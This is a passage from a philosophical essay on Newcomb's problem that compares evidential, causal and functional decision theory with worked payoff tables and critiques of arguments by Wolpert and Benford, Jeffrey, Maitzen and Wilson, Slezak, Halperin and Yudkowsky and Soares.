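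These can be very different. Suppose 100,000 people play, and the predictor expects only ten of them to take one box. It is right about 90% of those ten and 90% of everyone else:

| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor expects one box | 9 | 1 |
| The predictor expects both | 9,999 | 89,991 |

Of the 10,008 people who take one box, only nine get the million, so they average $899, while those who take both boxes average $1,011. An evidential decision theorist who knew this would take both boxes, even though the predictor is right 90% of the time.

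Schmidtz and Wright describe a predictor who has never been wrong. He doesn't have a million dollars, always leaves the opaque box empty, and has an assistant explain this to every player. Every player then takes both boxes, as he predicted. His perfect record is therefore no evidence of what would happen to someone who took one box.

These gaps matter to an evidential decision theorist, but filling them would not change a causal decision theorist's mind. She takes both boxes whatever the percentages are, provided that her choice cannot influence the contents, but she may not be sure of that. Schmidtz and Wright imagine an opaque box on a stage at the far end of an auditorium. The player can hear someone thumping around under the stage, and she knows that the predictor moonlights as a magician. With a million dollars at stake, she would be foolish simply to accept that the contents cannot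 change.

A simple model shows how little suspicion she needs. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor can still change the contents after seeing what she takes, so that it can make its prediction come true. If she takes one box instead of both, she gives up $1,000 for certain, but with probability *p* she gets a million that she would otherwise have lost. She should take one box if

1,000,000p > 1,000

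that is, if *p* is more than 0.001. Unless she is at least 99.9% confident that the predictor has made its last move, she should take one box. This holds whether the predictor started by putting the million in or by leaving the box empty.

If she dislikes risk, the starting contents do matter. Suppose she values money by its square root, so that a million dollars is worth 1,000 to her and a thousand dollars about 32. If the box started empty, she should take one box only if *p* is more than about 3.2%. If it started full, the threshold is about 0.05%, because taking both boxes would risk the million already there for an extra $1,000.

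In this model, a predictor who knows *p* and the player's attitude to risk can usually predict her choice correctly without special insight. If *p* is above a risk-neutral player's threshold, the predictor expects her to take one box and puts the million in it. If *p* is below the threshold, the predictor expects her to take both boxes and leaves that box empty.

So a missing fact can explain some disagreements. If one person suspects a trick and another does not, a causal decision theorist would advise them differently. Schmidtz and Wright go further and think the central question in the controversy is whether the player knows that she cannot influence the prediction. They say nobody would tell her to refuse another $1,000 if someone offered it while she was carrying the opaque box out.

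This is right if the predictor forecast only what she would do on the stage. But suppose it also forecast whether she would accept the offer at the door, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would accept. Then an evidential decision theorist would tell her to refuse, even though she is certain that the contents of the box under her arm cannot change.

### A complete version

We can test Wolpert and Benford's claim more fairly by filling all these gaps. Suppose 1,000 people have already played. On Tuesday, the predictor scanned their brains and found that 500 had a one-boxing character and 500 a two-boxing character. That night it put the million in the box for everyone with a one-boxing character and left the box empty for everyone else. On Wednesday the players chose, and nothing they did could change the contents. Nobody tossed a coin to decide, but one person in ten acted out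 of character.

| | Took one box | Took both |
|---|---|---|
| The million was in the box | 450 | 50 |
| The box was empty | 50 | 450 |

The predictor was right 90% of the time in both senses Levi distinguished. The next player knows all this and has been through the same procedure, but she has no idea which character she has.

An evidential decision theorist calculates the value of each choice from the results of people who made it. Of the people who took one box, 90% found the million, so she values taking one box at $900,000. She values taking both at 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. A causal decision theorist says that the million is there with probability ½ whatever the player does now, so she values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000.

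Both theorists accept every number in the table and agree about the order of events and what causes what. Neither needs another fact about the game to choose, so the paradox remains even when the game is completely specified.

Wolpert and Benford's formulas for Fearful's game and Realist's game both describe this table. Half the players took one box, and 90% of those found the million, which makes 45% of all players. Half the players also had the million in the box, and 90% of those took one box, which again makes 45%. Any joint distribution can be calculated either way, so the two formulas do not by themselves describe different games. This counts against the reply Wolpert and Benford would presumably make, that nobody has said which of the two games the player is in.

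Fearful and a causal decision theorist hold different quantities fixed when they consider changing the player's choice. Fearful keeps the accuracy at 90%, so the probability that the million is there is 90% if she takes one box and 10% if she takes both. A causal decision theorist keeps that probability at 50% and lets the accuracy change. She accepts that the million is probably there if the player in fact takes one box, but denies that it would have been more likely to be there if a player who takes both had taken one.

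The disagreement between EDT and CDT is about what stays fixed, which Wolpert and Benford treat as a missing fact about the game. They say they need only probability theory and the standard axioms of expected utility. Those axioms require the player to maximize expected value once she has a probability for each outcome of each act, but they don't specify whether she should get that probability by treating the act as evidence or by asking what it would cause.

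Realist is also a poor stand-in for a causal decision theorist, who need not share his belief that his choice is statistically independent of the prediction. The table shows that this belief is false. In this version, a player's character affects both the brain scan and her choice, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. A Bayes net could show this with arrows from character to the scan and to the choice, but Wolpert and Benford's nets contain only the choice and the prediction.

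The related argument that Nozick's original wording lacks causal information rests on the same confusion between causal and statistical independence. According to this argument, one-boxers assume that the prediction depends on the choice, while two-boxers assume that the choice is causally independent of the prediction and therefore has the same probability whatever the prediction was. These assumptions contradict each other, the argument goes, so the two sides must have different causal structures in mind. But a choice can be causally independent of the prediction and still correlated with it, so a two-boxer can accept that the predictor is very accurate without giving up causal independence.

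Nozick does not explain the predictor's method, but he says that the prediction comes first and that the choice does not affect it. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge in a note that, if the arrows stand for causes, Fearful's game contradicts the story, because the player would have to move first and the predictor would have to see her move. If the arrows stand only for statistical dependence, Realist's game contradicts the story, because the player's choice gives no information about the prediction. Since each game leaves out something that the story includes, neither just fills in missing details.

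This also explains why the order of events seems irrelevant to them. If the predictor watched the player choose and then filled the box, a causal decision theorist would take one box, for the same reason as in the trapdoor version. In the original game she would take both, even if all the percentages were the same. A model that contains only those percentages cannot represent her reason for choosing differently. Fearful's game would be a good model of the engineering question, in which a programmer sets the player's probability of taking one box before the scan.

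### Tables and programs

Another suggestion is that the two sides have simply drawn different tables. The usual table has a column for each possible prediction, and taking both boxes is better in every column. Schmidtz and Wright compare it with one that has a column for whether the predictor is right:

| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
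| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking one box pays more if the predictor is right, and taking both pays more if it is wrong, so neither act is better in both columns. If the predictor has a 90% chance of being right, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

The choice of table matters in the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, which gives each column the same probability whatever the act. Someone who uses this framework takes both boxes with the usual table and one box with the accuracy table. EDT's answer doesn't depend on the table, and neither does CDT's. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey allowed a column's probability to depend on the act. With his method, an evidential decision theorist calculates the same expected values from either table, $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both.

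A causal decision theorist can also use the accuracy table, but she will not give "the predictor is right" the same probability for both acts. Once the prediction is fixed, the player's choice determines whether it was right. Let *q* be the probability that the million is in the box. If she took one box, the predictor would be right with probability *q*, so taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q*. If she took both, it would be right with probability 1 − *q*, so taking both is worth

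1,000(1 − q) + 1,001,000q = 1,000,000q + 1,000

This is $1,000 more than taking one box pays, as in the usual table. Schmidtz and Wright are right that the way people divide up the possibilities can mislead them. But redrawing the table will not change the decision of someone who applies either theory correctly.

Di Lavore and colleagues also get a definite answer to Newcomb's problem from the formal language they used for the Monty Hall problem. They put $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Their program first chooses a prediction and an act independently and at random, which gives four equally likely combinations. The command OBSERVE(prediction = choice) then deletes the two in which the prediction is wrong. To find the value of taking both boxes, they add a command to observe that the player takes both, which leaves only an outcome of $1. Observing that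 she takes one box leaves only $10, so they recommend taking one box.

They also run a version with a predictor that is right 80% of the time. Taking one box is then worth 0.8 × $10 = $8, and taking both is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $11 = $3.

The program makes every step explicit, but its last command settles the dispute in favour of EDT. Observing an act means treating it as evidence, so the program computes the value of each outcome conditional on the act. A causal decision theorist could write a different program in the same language. Removing the mismatches leaves the prediction equally likely to be one box or both, so her program would draw a prediction with those odds, set the act without observing anything, and return the payoff. Taking both boxes would average $6 (equal chances of $1 and $11), and taking one would average $5 (equal chances of $0 and $10).

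Di Lavore and colleagues say it is generally accepted that a formalisation which ignores the statistical correlation gives the wrong answer. The causal program ignores the correlation when it sets the act, but a causal decision theorist would say the player should compare her options this way. Each side can use the language to state its calculation exactly, but not to determine which calculation to use.

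The random starting point also matters. If the 80% program began by predicting one box only 1% of the time, the same commands would give values of about $0.39 for one box and $1.03 for both. This is Levi's problem again, since knowing the predictor's accuracy is not enough without knowing how often it makes each prediction. Here formalisation does expose a missing fact that can change the evidential answer.

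### A choice between two sums

Some one-boxers think this analysis is unnecessary. The philosopher Lawrence Davis, whose 1977 argument Schmidtz and Wright discuss, said the player only has to ask which is bigger, a million dollars or a thousand. If she takes one box she will probably get the million, and if she takes both she will probably get the thousand.

A more mathematical version of the argument treats a decision problem as a list of acts, each with an expected value, from which a rational player picks the act with the highest value. If the predictor is perfect, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. A player offered these two sums without the story about boxes and predictors would choose the larger, and adding the story doesn't change which sum is larger.

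The arithmetic is right, but reducing the story to two sums requires first deciding what each act is worth, which is the disputed question. In the version with 1,000 previous players, an evidential decision theorist values taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. A causal decision theorist values them at $500,000 and $501,000. Both theorists pick the larger sum, but they disagree about which two sums represent Newcomb's problem.

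Two-boxers have an equally short argument. As Schmidtz and Wright put it, the player can have whatever is in the opaque box, or she can have that plus $1,000. This description omits the predictor's accuracy, just as Davis's omits the fact that the contents are already settled.

The essay *How Not to Solve Newcomb's Paradox* turns each simplification into a separate thought experiment. One room has a machine with two buttons. Over thousands of trials, people who pressed one button received $1,000 and people who pressed the other received $1,000,000. Another room has two boxes, a clear one with $1,000 inside and a black one that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing, and nobody has made a prediction. Everyone should press the million-dollar button in the first room and take both boxes in the second. According to the essay, neither room contains Newcomb's paradox, because each leaves out one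 of the two conflicting considerations.

That is a good reply to both short arguments. Even the button room is simple only because visitors assume that the buttons control the payout. If the experimenter explained that the machine had scanned each visitor at the door and loaded the money before they reached the buttons, and that one button released all of it while the other held back $1,000, a causal decision theorist would change her answer, even though the payout records would be the same.

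The essay favors two-boxing as the more rational choice but denies that this solves the paradox. It compares the paradox to the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, and says that arguing over which animal it really is misses the point. The comparison fits people who have not noticed that the story supports both arguments, but not the theorists who have the full table. They see both arguments and still disagree about which one should decide what the player does.

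## Newcomb's problem as a choice nobody could make

Wolpert and Benford thought that the usual story conflates two games, each with a right answer. A harsher view is that the story describes no coherent choice, so there is no right answer. If so, even the complete version with 1,000 previous players must contain a hidden fault, although both sides accept every fact in it.

### Jeffrey's staircase

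Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out the theory now called EDT. He later accepted Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision and thought that taking both boxes was correct. Then he changed his mind again, arguing in *Decision*, an undated draft chapter, that the problem gives the player so much information that she has nothing left to decide.

The argument uses conditional probabilities of two kinds. An ordinary decision problem says how likely each state is given each act, such as how likely the opaque box is to be empty if the player takes both boxes. Newcomb's problem also says how likely each act is given each state, because the contents of the box are a good guide to what she will do. Together, these figures determine how likely she is to take both boxes:

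P(both) / P(one) = [P(both | empty) × P(empty | one)] / [P(one | empty) × P(empty | both)]

In the version with 1,000 players, this is (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 1, so she must think she is equally likely to take one box or both. But once she has decided, the probability of one of these acts will be close to 1, so at least one of the other figures must change while she deliberates.

The student's chance of passing the exam if she studies is 90%, however likely she thinks she is to study. Jeffrey takes this kind of stability to be what distinguishes a causal relationship. In Newcomb's problem, the stable probabilities are those connecting the player's character to her act and to the contents of the box. As the player becomes surer of her character, she can infer less from her act about what is in the box.

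Jeffrey illustrates this with an urn that contains tickets marked 1 and 2 in an unknown proportion. One draw determines the player's choice, and an independent draw determines the prediction. At first she thinks every proportion equally likely. The probability that the predictor drew a 2 is then 2/3 if she takes both boxes and 1/3 if she takes one. EDT recommends one box, since a gap of 0.001 between these probabilities would be enough. But as she deliberates, suppose she becomes more confident that the urn contains mostly 2s. The gap shrinks, and once she is about 99.9% sure that she will take both boxes, it falls below 0.001 and EDT recommends taking both. EDT also recommends taking both if she becomes almost sure that she will take one.

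EDT's advice has changed although nothing in the game has. Jeffrey concludes that she is discovering how her mind is already made up more than she is making it up. He admits that this may be true of ordinary deliberation too. But ordinarily a person's character affects the outcome only through what she does, whereas here it has also affected the box directly. He compares the problem to the staircase in an M. C. Escher print, which nobody could build because it climbs all the way round and arrives back where it started, although no single step looks wrong.

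Jeffrey has shown that the player cannot keep all these figures fixed as her own probabilities while she decides, but it doesn't follow that she cannot decide. The table records what other people did, and she can accept it without remaining 50% confident about her own choice until she makes it. Jeffrey himself says that she can surely take one box or both, as she chooses. The shifting figures are not a problem for a causal decision theorist either, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more at every stage.

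The difficulty mainly affects EDT. Jeffrey says that if Newcomb problems are bogus, his 1965 formula is adequate for all genuine decisions. That would be convenient for EDT, but a theory that gives unstable advice about a game may itself be at fault.

### An endless description

Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody even understands the problem. Their argument goes like this:

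1. What it is rational for the player to do depends on what she believes.
2. If she does not believe that the contents of the opaque box depend on a prediction about her, she should obviously take both boxes, since she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. That is not Newcomb's problem.
3. So she must believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take.
4. This is incomplete until someone says in what circumstances she will take them. They cannot be the circumstances in step 2. They must be ones in which she believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take.
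5. The phrase "how many boxes she will take" has now come back, and the same question arises about it again, without end.
6. Replacing the phrase with "two" would stop the regress. But then she would believe that the predictor expects her to take two boxes and has left the opaque box empty, and again she should obviously take both.
7. The problem is therefore either trivial or infinitely long to describe, and nobody can understand an infinitely long description.

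They say this holds whatever the predictor's accuracy and method, and however much money is in the boxes.

Step 4 proves too much. Suppose a friend tells you at lunch that she has written down what you will order. You understand her at once, even though you will order knowing she has made a prediction. By the reasoning in step 4, her remark would take infinitely many words to explain. Maitzen and Wilson say that "those circumstances" is no answer until someone spells out the circumstances. But you know which lunch your friend means without a full description of it.

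Step 6 is not the only alternative to the regress either. The player can believe that there is a forecast without believing that it is "two", just as you can believe that your friend wrote down some dish without believing that she wrote down the soup.

Maitzen and Wilson also consider a version that never mentions prediction. The player accepts that the million is likely to be there if she takes one box and unlikely if she takes both. They object that a probability conditional on taking one box is undefined if she is certain she won't take just one. A rational player, they say, will be certain of this unless she already accepts that one-boxers probably find the million, and she can accept that only if she isn't already certain she won't be one of them. But she can meet both conditions at once, even though each seems to require the other first. A player who has not made up her mind gives each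 act some probability, so the conditional probabilities are defined from the start.

### A game against oneself

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks that Maitzen and Wilson have found a symptom of something more familiar. In his view, the problem is perfectly intelligible but paradoxical in the same way as the sentence "This sentence is false". The predictor, whom he calls a demon, reflects the player's own decision back at her, so that she is playing against herself without realising it. He reduces the problem to two statements:

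- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together, the premises imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. Slezak thinks people keep looking for a solution because the mind is prone to such illusions when it tries to understand itself.

The two statements contradict each other, but Newcomb's problem requires neither. A player who wants money has a reason to contradict a forecast of one box, since she would get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. She has no reason to contradict a forecast of two, since she would get nothing instead of $1,000. A two-boxer takes both boxes whatever the forecast is, rather than choosing its opposite. The problem doesn't require the second statement either, since Slezak's own predictor is right only 95% of the time.

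Slezak rejects ordinary explanations of how the predictor works. He says that if it relied on an earlier brain state, the player might still depart from what that state indicated, and a reliable predictor would have to anticipate that too. He therefore treats the link between choice and prediction as occult. But a predictor that is right 95% of the time can miss some changes of mind, and Nozick suggested that the predictor might use advanced science.

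Slezak even proposes a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity that starts about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. A computer could use this signal to put the million in the box, or leave it empty, before the subject consciously chooses. Slezak says the subject would face exactly the same choice problem. If that is right, the problem cannot be contradictory, because a contradictory situation could not be set up in a laboratory. For a causal decision theorist, the right choice would depend on whether the early brain activity is itself the decision. If it is, the decision causes the payment, and she should take one box.

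### Prediction and freedom

A simpler argument that appeared online in November 2025 is that reliable prediction removes free choice. If someone can predict the player's act better than chance, however hard she tries to prevent the prediction, she is not free with respect to that act. Asking what she should choose is then like asking what an already wired circuit should choose to output. If she is free, she can fool the predictor, so she may as well take both boxes.

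The condition about trying matters. If someone predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow and you do, you may still have chosen freely, because you were not trying to prove them wrong. But suppose they bet you $100,000 that they can predict which side of the bed you will get out of each day for a month, and be right more than 75% of the time. According to the argument, if they win, you were not choosing freely, because even that much money could not make you unpredictable.

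The predictor's good record does not show that Newcomb's player is unfree in this sense, because its past successes may have involved people who were doing what they thought best, as in the first bed example. To apply the test, we would need to know how well the predictor does against people who try to fool it. Even losing the bet would show only that you are bad at behaving randomly, and on any given morning you could still have got out on the other side if you had wanted to.

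Others in the discussion replied that a predictable procedure still determines its own output. A calculator prints 83 when someone enters 71 + 12. Anyone who can add could have predicted this, but the prediction doesn't make the answer 83. Likewise, the player's own reasoning determines what she does, and a good predictor has to follow that reasoning to forecast her choice correctly.

The defence was that an agent has a choice only if it can take a different option right up to the moment of deciding. Nobody asks, for example, whether a calculator *should* print 83 or 84. The critics answered that choosing is weighing reasons and reaching a conclusion, and that a computer copy of a person would still do this even though its program fixed the result.

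This is the old dispute over whether free will is compatible with determinism, and it is not specific to Newcomb's problem. If predictability in principle removed choice, the student would have no choice about whether to study in a deterministic world either. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, say that Newcomb's problem is incoherent only on certain views of free will, such as the view that a free decision is completely independent of earlier events. They point out that we can predict that someone with left-wing opinions will probably support gun registration without casting doubt on her autonomy. A predictor would take away one of the player's options by chaining the transparent box to the table, but not merely by knowing that she will leave it there.

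Deciding can still have a point even when you are certain what you will do. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are impervious to your decisions. If you have a 30% chance of developing a genetic disease and can do nothing to change it, the outcome is uncertain but impervious. You may be certain that you will marry your partner, yet whether you do still depends on your decision.

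Hieronymi also considers a woman whose best friend confidently predicts that she will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend and believes the prediction, but she has not yet decided. As she comes to see the reasons for adopting, she does not need to put the prediction out of her mind, and her trust in her friend's judgment may grow. Hieronymi is not writing about Newcomb's problem, but the distinction applies to it. For a causal decision theorist, the contents of the opaque box are impervious to the player's choice, but the number of boxes she takes still depends on that choice, even if she is certain what she will do.

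### Two moments of choice

On another view, the player has a choice, but people confuse two times at which she could make it. The economist Basil Halperin, in *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, gives the same advice as the causal decision theorist on Monday and Wednesday: commit to one box while that can still affect the prediction, and otherwise take both. Economists call this a time consistency problem because she would earlier have wanted herself to take one box, but wants to take both when the moment comes. The question "one box or two?" therefore has no right answer unless it specifies when she is choosing.

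Central banks face a problem with the same structure. A bank wants people to expect low inflation, but once they have set wages on that basis, it can gain by letting prices rise faster. People foresee this and expect high inflation, so the bank does better if it can commit to low inflation in advance. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 1977. Halperin says it matches Newcomb's problem exactly and that standard decision theory can handle both.

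He also points out that some versions of Newcomb's problem contain a hidden commitment. Suppose the player writes a computer program, the predictor reads it, and the program then chooses the boxes. She has made her only choice before the prediction. If she could rewrite the program after the predictor had read it, she would again be tempted to take both boxes.

This clears up any argument in which one person is talking about Monday and the other about Wednesday. But an evidential decision theorist takes one box even on Wednesday. Halperin would take both then because the player cannot change the atoms in the opaque box. This is the familiar causal argument, so he takes a side in the dispute.

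Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem as legitimate against Maitzen and Wilson and against Slezak, but he too separates intending from acting. He compares it to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you ill for a day. You get the money even if you don't drink it. Burgess says both cases show that you can have a reason to intend an action without having a reason to do it.

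Viger and colleagues doubt that a rational player can separate her interview with the predictor from her later choice. They compare her to a golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons that following through cannot affect where the ball goes once she has hit it. The golfer decides to stop her swing at contact and hits one bad shot after another, because a swing that is going to stop early is already a bad swing when it reaches the ball. They conclude that the interview and the choice are parts of a single process, and that the player should take one box. The comparison gives her a good reason to prepare to take one box. But if a golfer has already hit the ball well and finds that she can still stop, stopping will not spoil the shot, and two-boxers make the same argument about the player's later choice.

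### Defiance, coin tosses and fallible predictors

People suspect the game is impossible partly because they imagine a predictor that can never be wrong. The earlier example of an impossible game showed that such a predictor cannot announce its forecasts to a player who always does the opposite of what it predicts. The same problem arises if the player can work out the forecast herself, for instance by running the predictor's program.

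But Newcomb's predictor keeps its forecast secret, and a player who only wants money would not defy a forecast just to prove it wrong. If the predictor told her that it expected her to take both boxes, she would take both and get $1,000, because the opaque box would be empty. The predictor could tell every such player this and always be right.

A player can also limit the predictor's accuracy by tossing a fair coin that it cannot foresee, because no forecast of her choice then has more than a 50% chance of being right. Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to choose at random, so she would average only $500. Without this rule, the predictor might forecast whichever choice is more likely, and she could exploit that with a device that picks only the opaque box 51% of the time and both boxes otherwise. She would always find the million and would average $1,000,490.

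A predictor therefore can't be right about every possible player if players can decide by tossing a coin it can't foresee, but it can still have a good record. If one player in five tosses a fair coin and the predictor is right about all the others, it is right 90% of the time overall.

EDT and CDT still conflict when the predictor is right only 60% of the time, whichever choice the player makes, so the conflict requires neither a perfect predictor nor a logical paradox. Such a predictor might use a personality questionnaire whose scoring the player does not know. It could not just ask her what she was going to do and believe her answer, because she would then know what was in the box. Since 60% is above the 50.05% threshold, EDT still recommends taking one box, with an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000 for taking both. CDT still recommends taking both.

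The arguments from defiance and coin tosses don't rule out this predictor, since it can be wrong about contrary players and coin tossers and still be right 60% of the time. Slezak's contradiction disappears too, because the predictor is often wrong about what the player chooses. Maitzen and Wilson's regress doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, so lowering it to 60% doesn't affect their argument.

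Jeffrey's argument also holds. If the predictor is right 60% of the time in both of Levi's senses, the formula again gives even odds that the player will take both boxes, and the figures still cannot all stay the same while she decides. But this shows only that EDT's advice can shift as she deliberates. Halperin's point holds too, because a player who could bind herself before the questionnaire, in a way that affected her answers, would have a reason to do so.

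The argument about freedom applies to any predictor that would beat chance no matter how hard people tried to defy it. A 60% success rate alone does not show that a predictor would meet this condition. If it would, the argument would imply that a player had no choice, even though people in her position acted against the prediction two times in five.

### The choice of what kind of agent to be

In December 2025, one participant in the online discussion agreed that reliable prediction removes the choice between the boxes, but argued that dissolving the paradox this way achieves little. Before the predictor arrives, a person can still choose what kind of agent to be or what decision procedure to follow, and Newcomb's problem remains a useful test of that choice. The defender of the original argument agreed that the two choices raise separate questions, but saw no reason to expect a single theory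 to answer both.

The reply includes an unnecessary concession that the player has no choice when she faces the boxes. A good enough predictor could also forecast what kind of agent she will decide to become, so if prediction removed choice, it would remove that one too. If it doesn't, she still has a choice at the boxes, and she needs to decide both what kind of agent to become and which boxes to take.

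## Newcomb's problem as a question of which agent to build

Choosing what kind of agent to be is easier than choosing between the boxes. In Halperin's example, on Monday the player submits a computer program that will choose for her, and she cannot change it afterwards. On Tuesday the predictor reads the code and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. On Wednesday the program runs, and the player keeps whatever it collects.

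### The submitted program

If the predictor always reads code correctly, a program that takes one box earns her $1,000,000 and a program that takes both earns her $1,000. If the predictor gets one program in a hundred wrong, the average payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, as in the evidential calculation for the original game. Here a causal decision theorist accepts the same figures, because the program she submits on Monday influences the prediction on Tuesday. Followers of both theories therefore submit the one-boxing program, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

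She might try to get another $1,000 with a program that checks the calendar and takes one box on Tuesday but both on Wednesday. If the predictor only watches the program run on Tuesday, this earns $1,001,000, and she should submit it. But a predictor who reads the line about the calendar will leave the box empty.

A causal decision theorist would not submit a program that reasons as she does, because the predictor would see from the code that the program takes both boxes.

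People do not arrive with readable code, but a teacher or legislator could still ask which way of deciding to instil in them. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often call one theory better than another without saying what "better" means. He scores a theory by the average payoff that would result from getting a whole population to follow it. Let *c* be the probability that the predictor expects a person to take both boxes if the population follows CDT, and *e* the same probability if it follows EDT. If EDT's followers take one box and CDT's take both, the averages are:

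CDT: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − c)

EDT: 1,000,000(1 − e)

CDT does better when c − e is less than 0.001, the ratio of the small sum to the large one. So the teacher needs to know how much her lessons would change the predictions, and she can't learn this from the predictor's past accuracy. Suppose the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and has been right 90% of the time. Lessons in decision theory change none of these, so c equals e, and pupils who learn CDT end up $1,000 richer than pupils who learn EDT. If the predictor uses eye movements or brain activity, the lessons may change the predictions a great deal, and if they do, pupils who learn EDT do far better.

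Even the engineering question therefore has no answer until someone specifies how the predictor works. Causal and evidential decision theorists should then agree on the answer, because Sjölander's score measures what installing a theory would cause. Two theories get the same score if they lead everyone to the same act and the predictor treats their followers alike.

### Functional decision theory

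Functional decision theorists want the player at the boxes to reason like the programmer on Monday. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask her to think of her way of deciding as a fixed mathematical function from beliefs and goals to an act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither influences the other. If the predictor has an accurate model of the player's reasoning, her choice and the prediction are related in the same way, because both depend on the output of one function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship subjunctive dependence. It includes ordinary cause and effect but excludes coincidences, such as both calculators being pink, because a different color for one would not have changed the color of the other.

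A player who follows FDT, whom they call Fiona, reasons like this when the predictor is right 99% of the time:

1. My act and the prediction both depend on what my decision function gives out.
2. Suppose it gives out "one box". Then I take one box, and the million is there with probability 99%. That is worth $990,000.
3. Suppose it gives out "both boxes". Then I take both, and the million is there with probability 1%. That is worth $11,000.
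4. So it gives out "one box".

CDT and FDT have nearly the same formula:

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(f = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the result, and *f* is the output of the agent's own decision function. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's do(…) instruction means setting one variable to a chosen value and then changing only what depends on it. A causal decision theorist sets her physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas Fiona sets the output of her decision function, which also changes the prediction. In this game she calculates the same expected values as an evidential decision theorist, but she would ignore a correlation that did not run through her decision function.

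Fiona has no reason to change her mind at the end, even though she is nearly certain that she will take one box and so is about 99% sure that the million is there. When she considers taking the other box as well, she supposes that her function outputs "both boxes", and under that supposition the opaque box is probably empty. She does not believe that her choice sends any signal into the past.

FDT needs a way to tell true counterpossibles (conditionals with an impossible "if" clause) from false ones, and nobody has supplied one. What a function outputs for a particular input is a matter of logic. If Fiona's function outputs "one box", it is as impossible for it to output "both boxes" as it is for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. On the standard account of conditionals, all counterpossibles are true, so it is true that if the function output "both boxes", the box would be empty, and also true that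 the box would be full. Fiona needs an account that accepts the first conditional and rejects the second. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory one and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats it as a separate challenge from the theory's counterintuitive results.

Asking "What if I used a different function?" does not avoid the problem. The predictor modelled the function Fiona actually has, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently to change the prediction.

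Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. The comparison fits Fiona while she is deliberating and does not yet know what her function will output, but it fits less well once she has reached step 4 and still has to say what would have followed from a different output.

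The gap also affects which games FDT covers. A predictor that simulates the player's reasoning clearly depends on her decision function. One that uses her age and education seems not to, and one that uses a personality questionnaire is somewhere in between. Fiona may therefore want to know more about the predictor's method even when followers of EDT and CDT both consider the problem fully specified. In the version with 1,000 previous players, she could ask whether the brain scan modelled their reasoning or detected a trait that correlated with it. Learning that it modelled their reasoning would not end the disagreement, because she would take one box and the causal decision theorist would still take both.

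Levinstein and Soares brought FDT into the *Journal of Philosophy* with *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains why he thinks the theory is wrong.

### Why aren't you rich?

The main argument for FDT is that its followers do better. Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she adopted the "correct" theory and got less out of life. One-boxers have long made a shorter version of this argument by asking two-boxers why they aren't rich if they're so smart.

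In the earlier game with 1,000 players, those who took one box averaged $900,000 and those who took both averaged $101,000. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the two-boxers' reply in 1978, arguing that the predictor rewards irrationality, so the gap is no evidence that the one-boxers chose well. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone can design a game to reward any theory. For example, a predictor could pay everyone who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make it a good way to decide. But they say Newcomb's game is fair because the predictor responds only to which boxes people will take, not to how they decide.

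That answers the charge that the predictor pays people for reasoning badly. Gibbard and Harper need only the weaker claim that it pays people it expects to act irrationally. The two sides disagree about whether taking one box is irrational, so neither can assume its own answer.

David Lewis replied in 1981 that the two-boxers never had a chance at the million. Of the 1,000 players, 500 faced an empty box, and no choice open to them on Wednesday would have paid more than $1,000. The one-boxers' average is higher only because most of them faced a full box. This argument does not depend on calling anyone irrational.

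Both sides accept the figures but disagree about which to compare. One-boxers compare everyone who took one box with everyone who took both, while Lewis compares only people whose boxes had the same contents. To say which comparison shows that a choice was good, we must first decide whether to hold the contents fixed, so the argument from wealth assumes an answer to the question it is meant to settle.

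Yudkowsky defines rationality partly by results. Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes him as saying that a rational agent will "never end up envying someone else's mere choices". Rachel, who takes both boxes, may envy someone's genes if the predictor rewards genes. But according to Yudkowsky, she envies Irene, who takes one box, only for her choice, and Rachel could have made that choice herself. He would first look at which agents leave with the most money and then work out from them what is reasonable.

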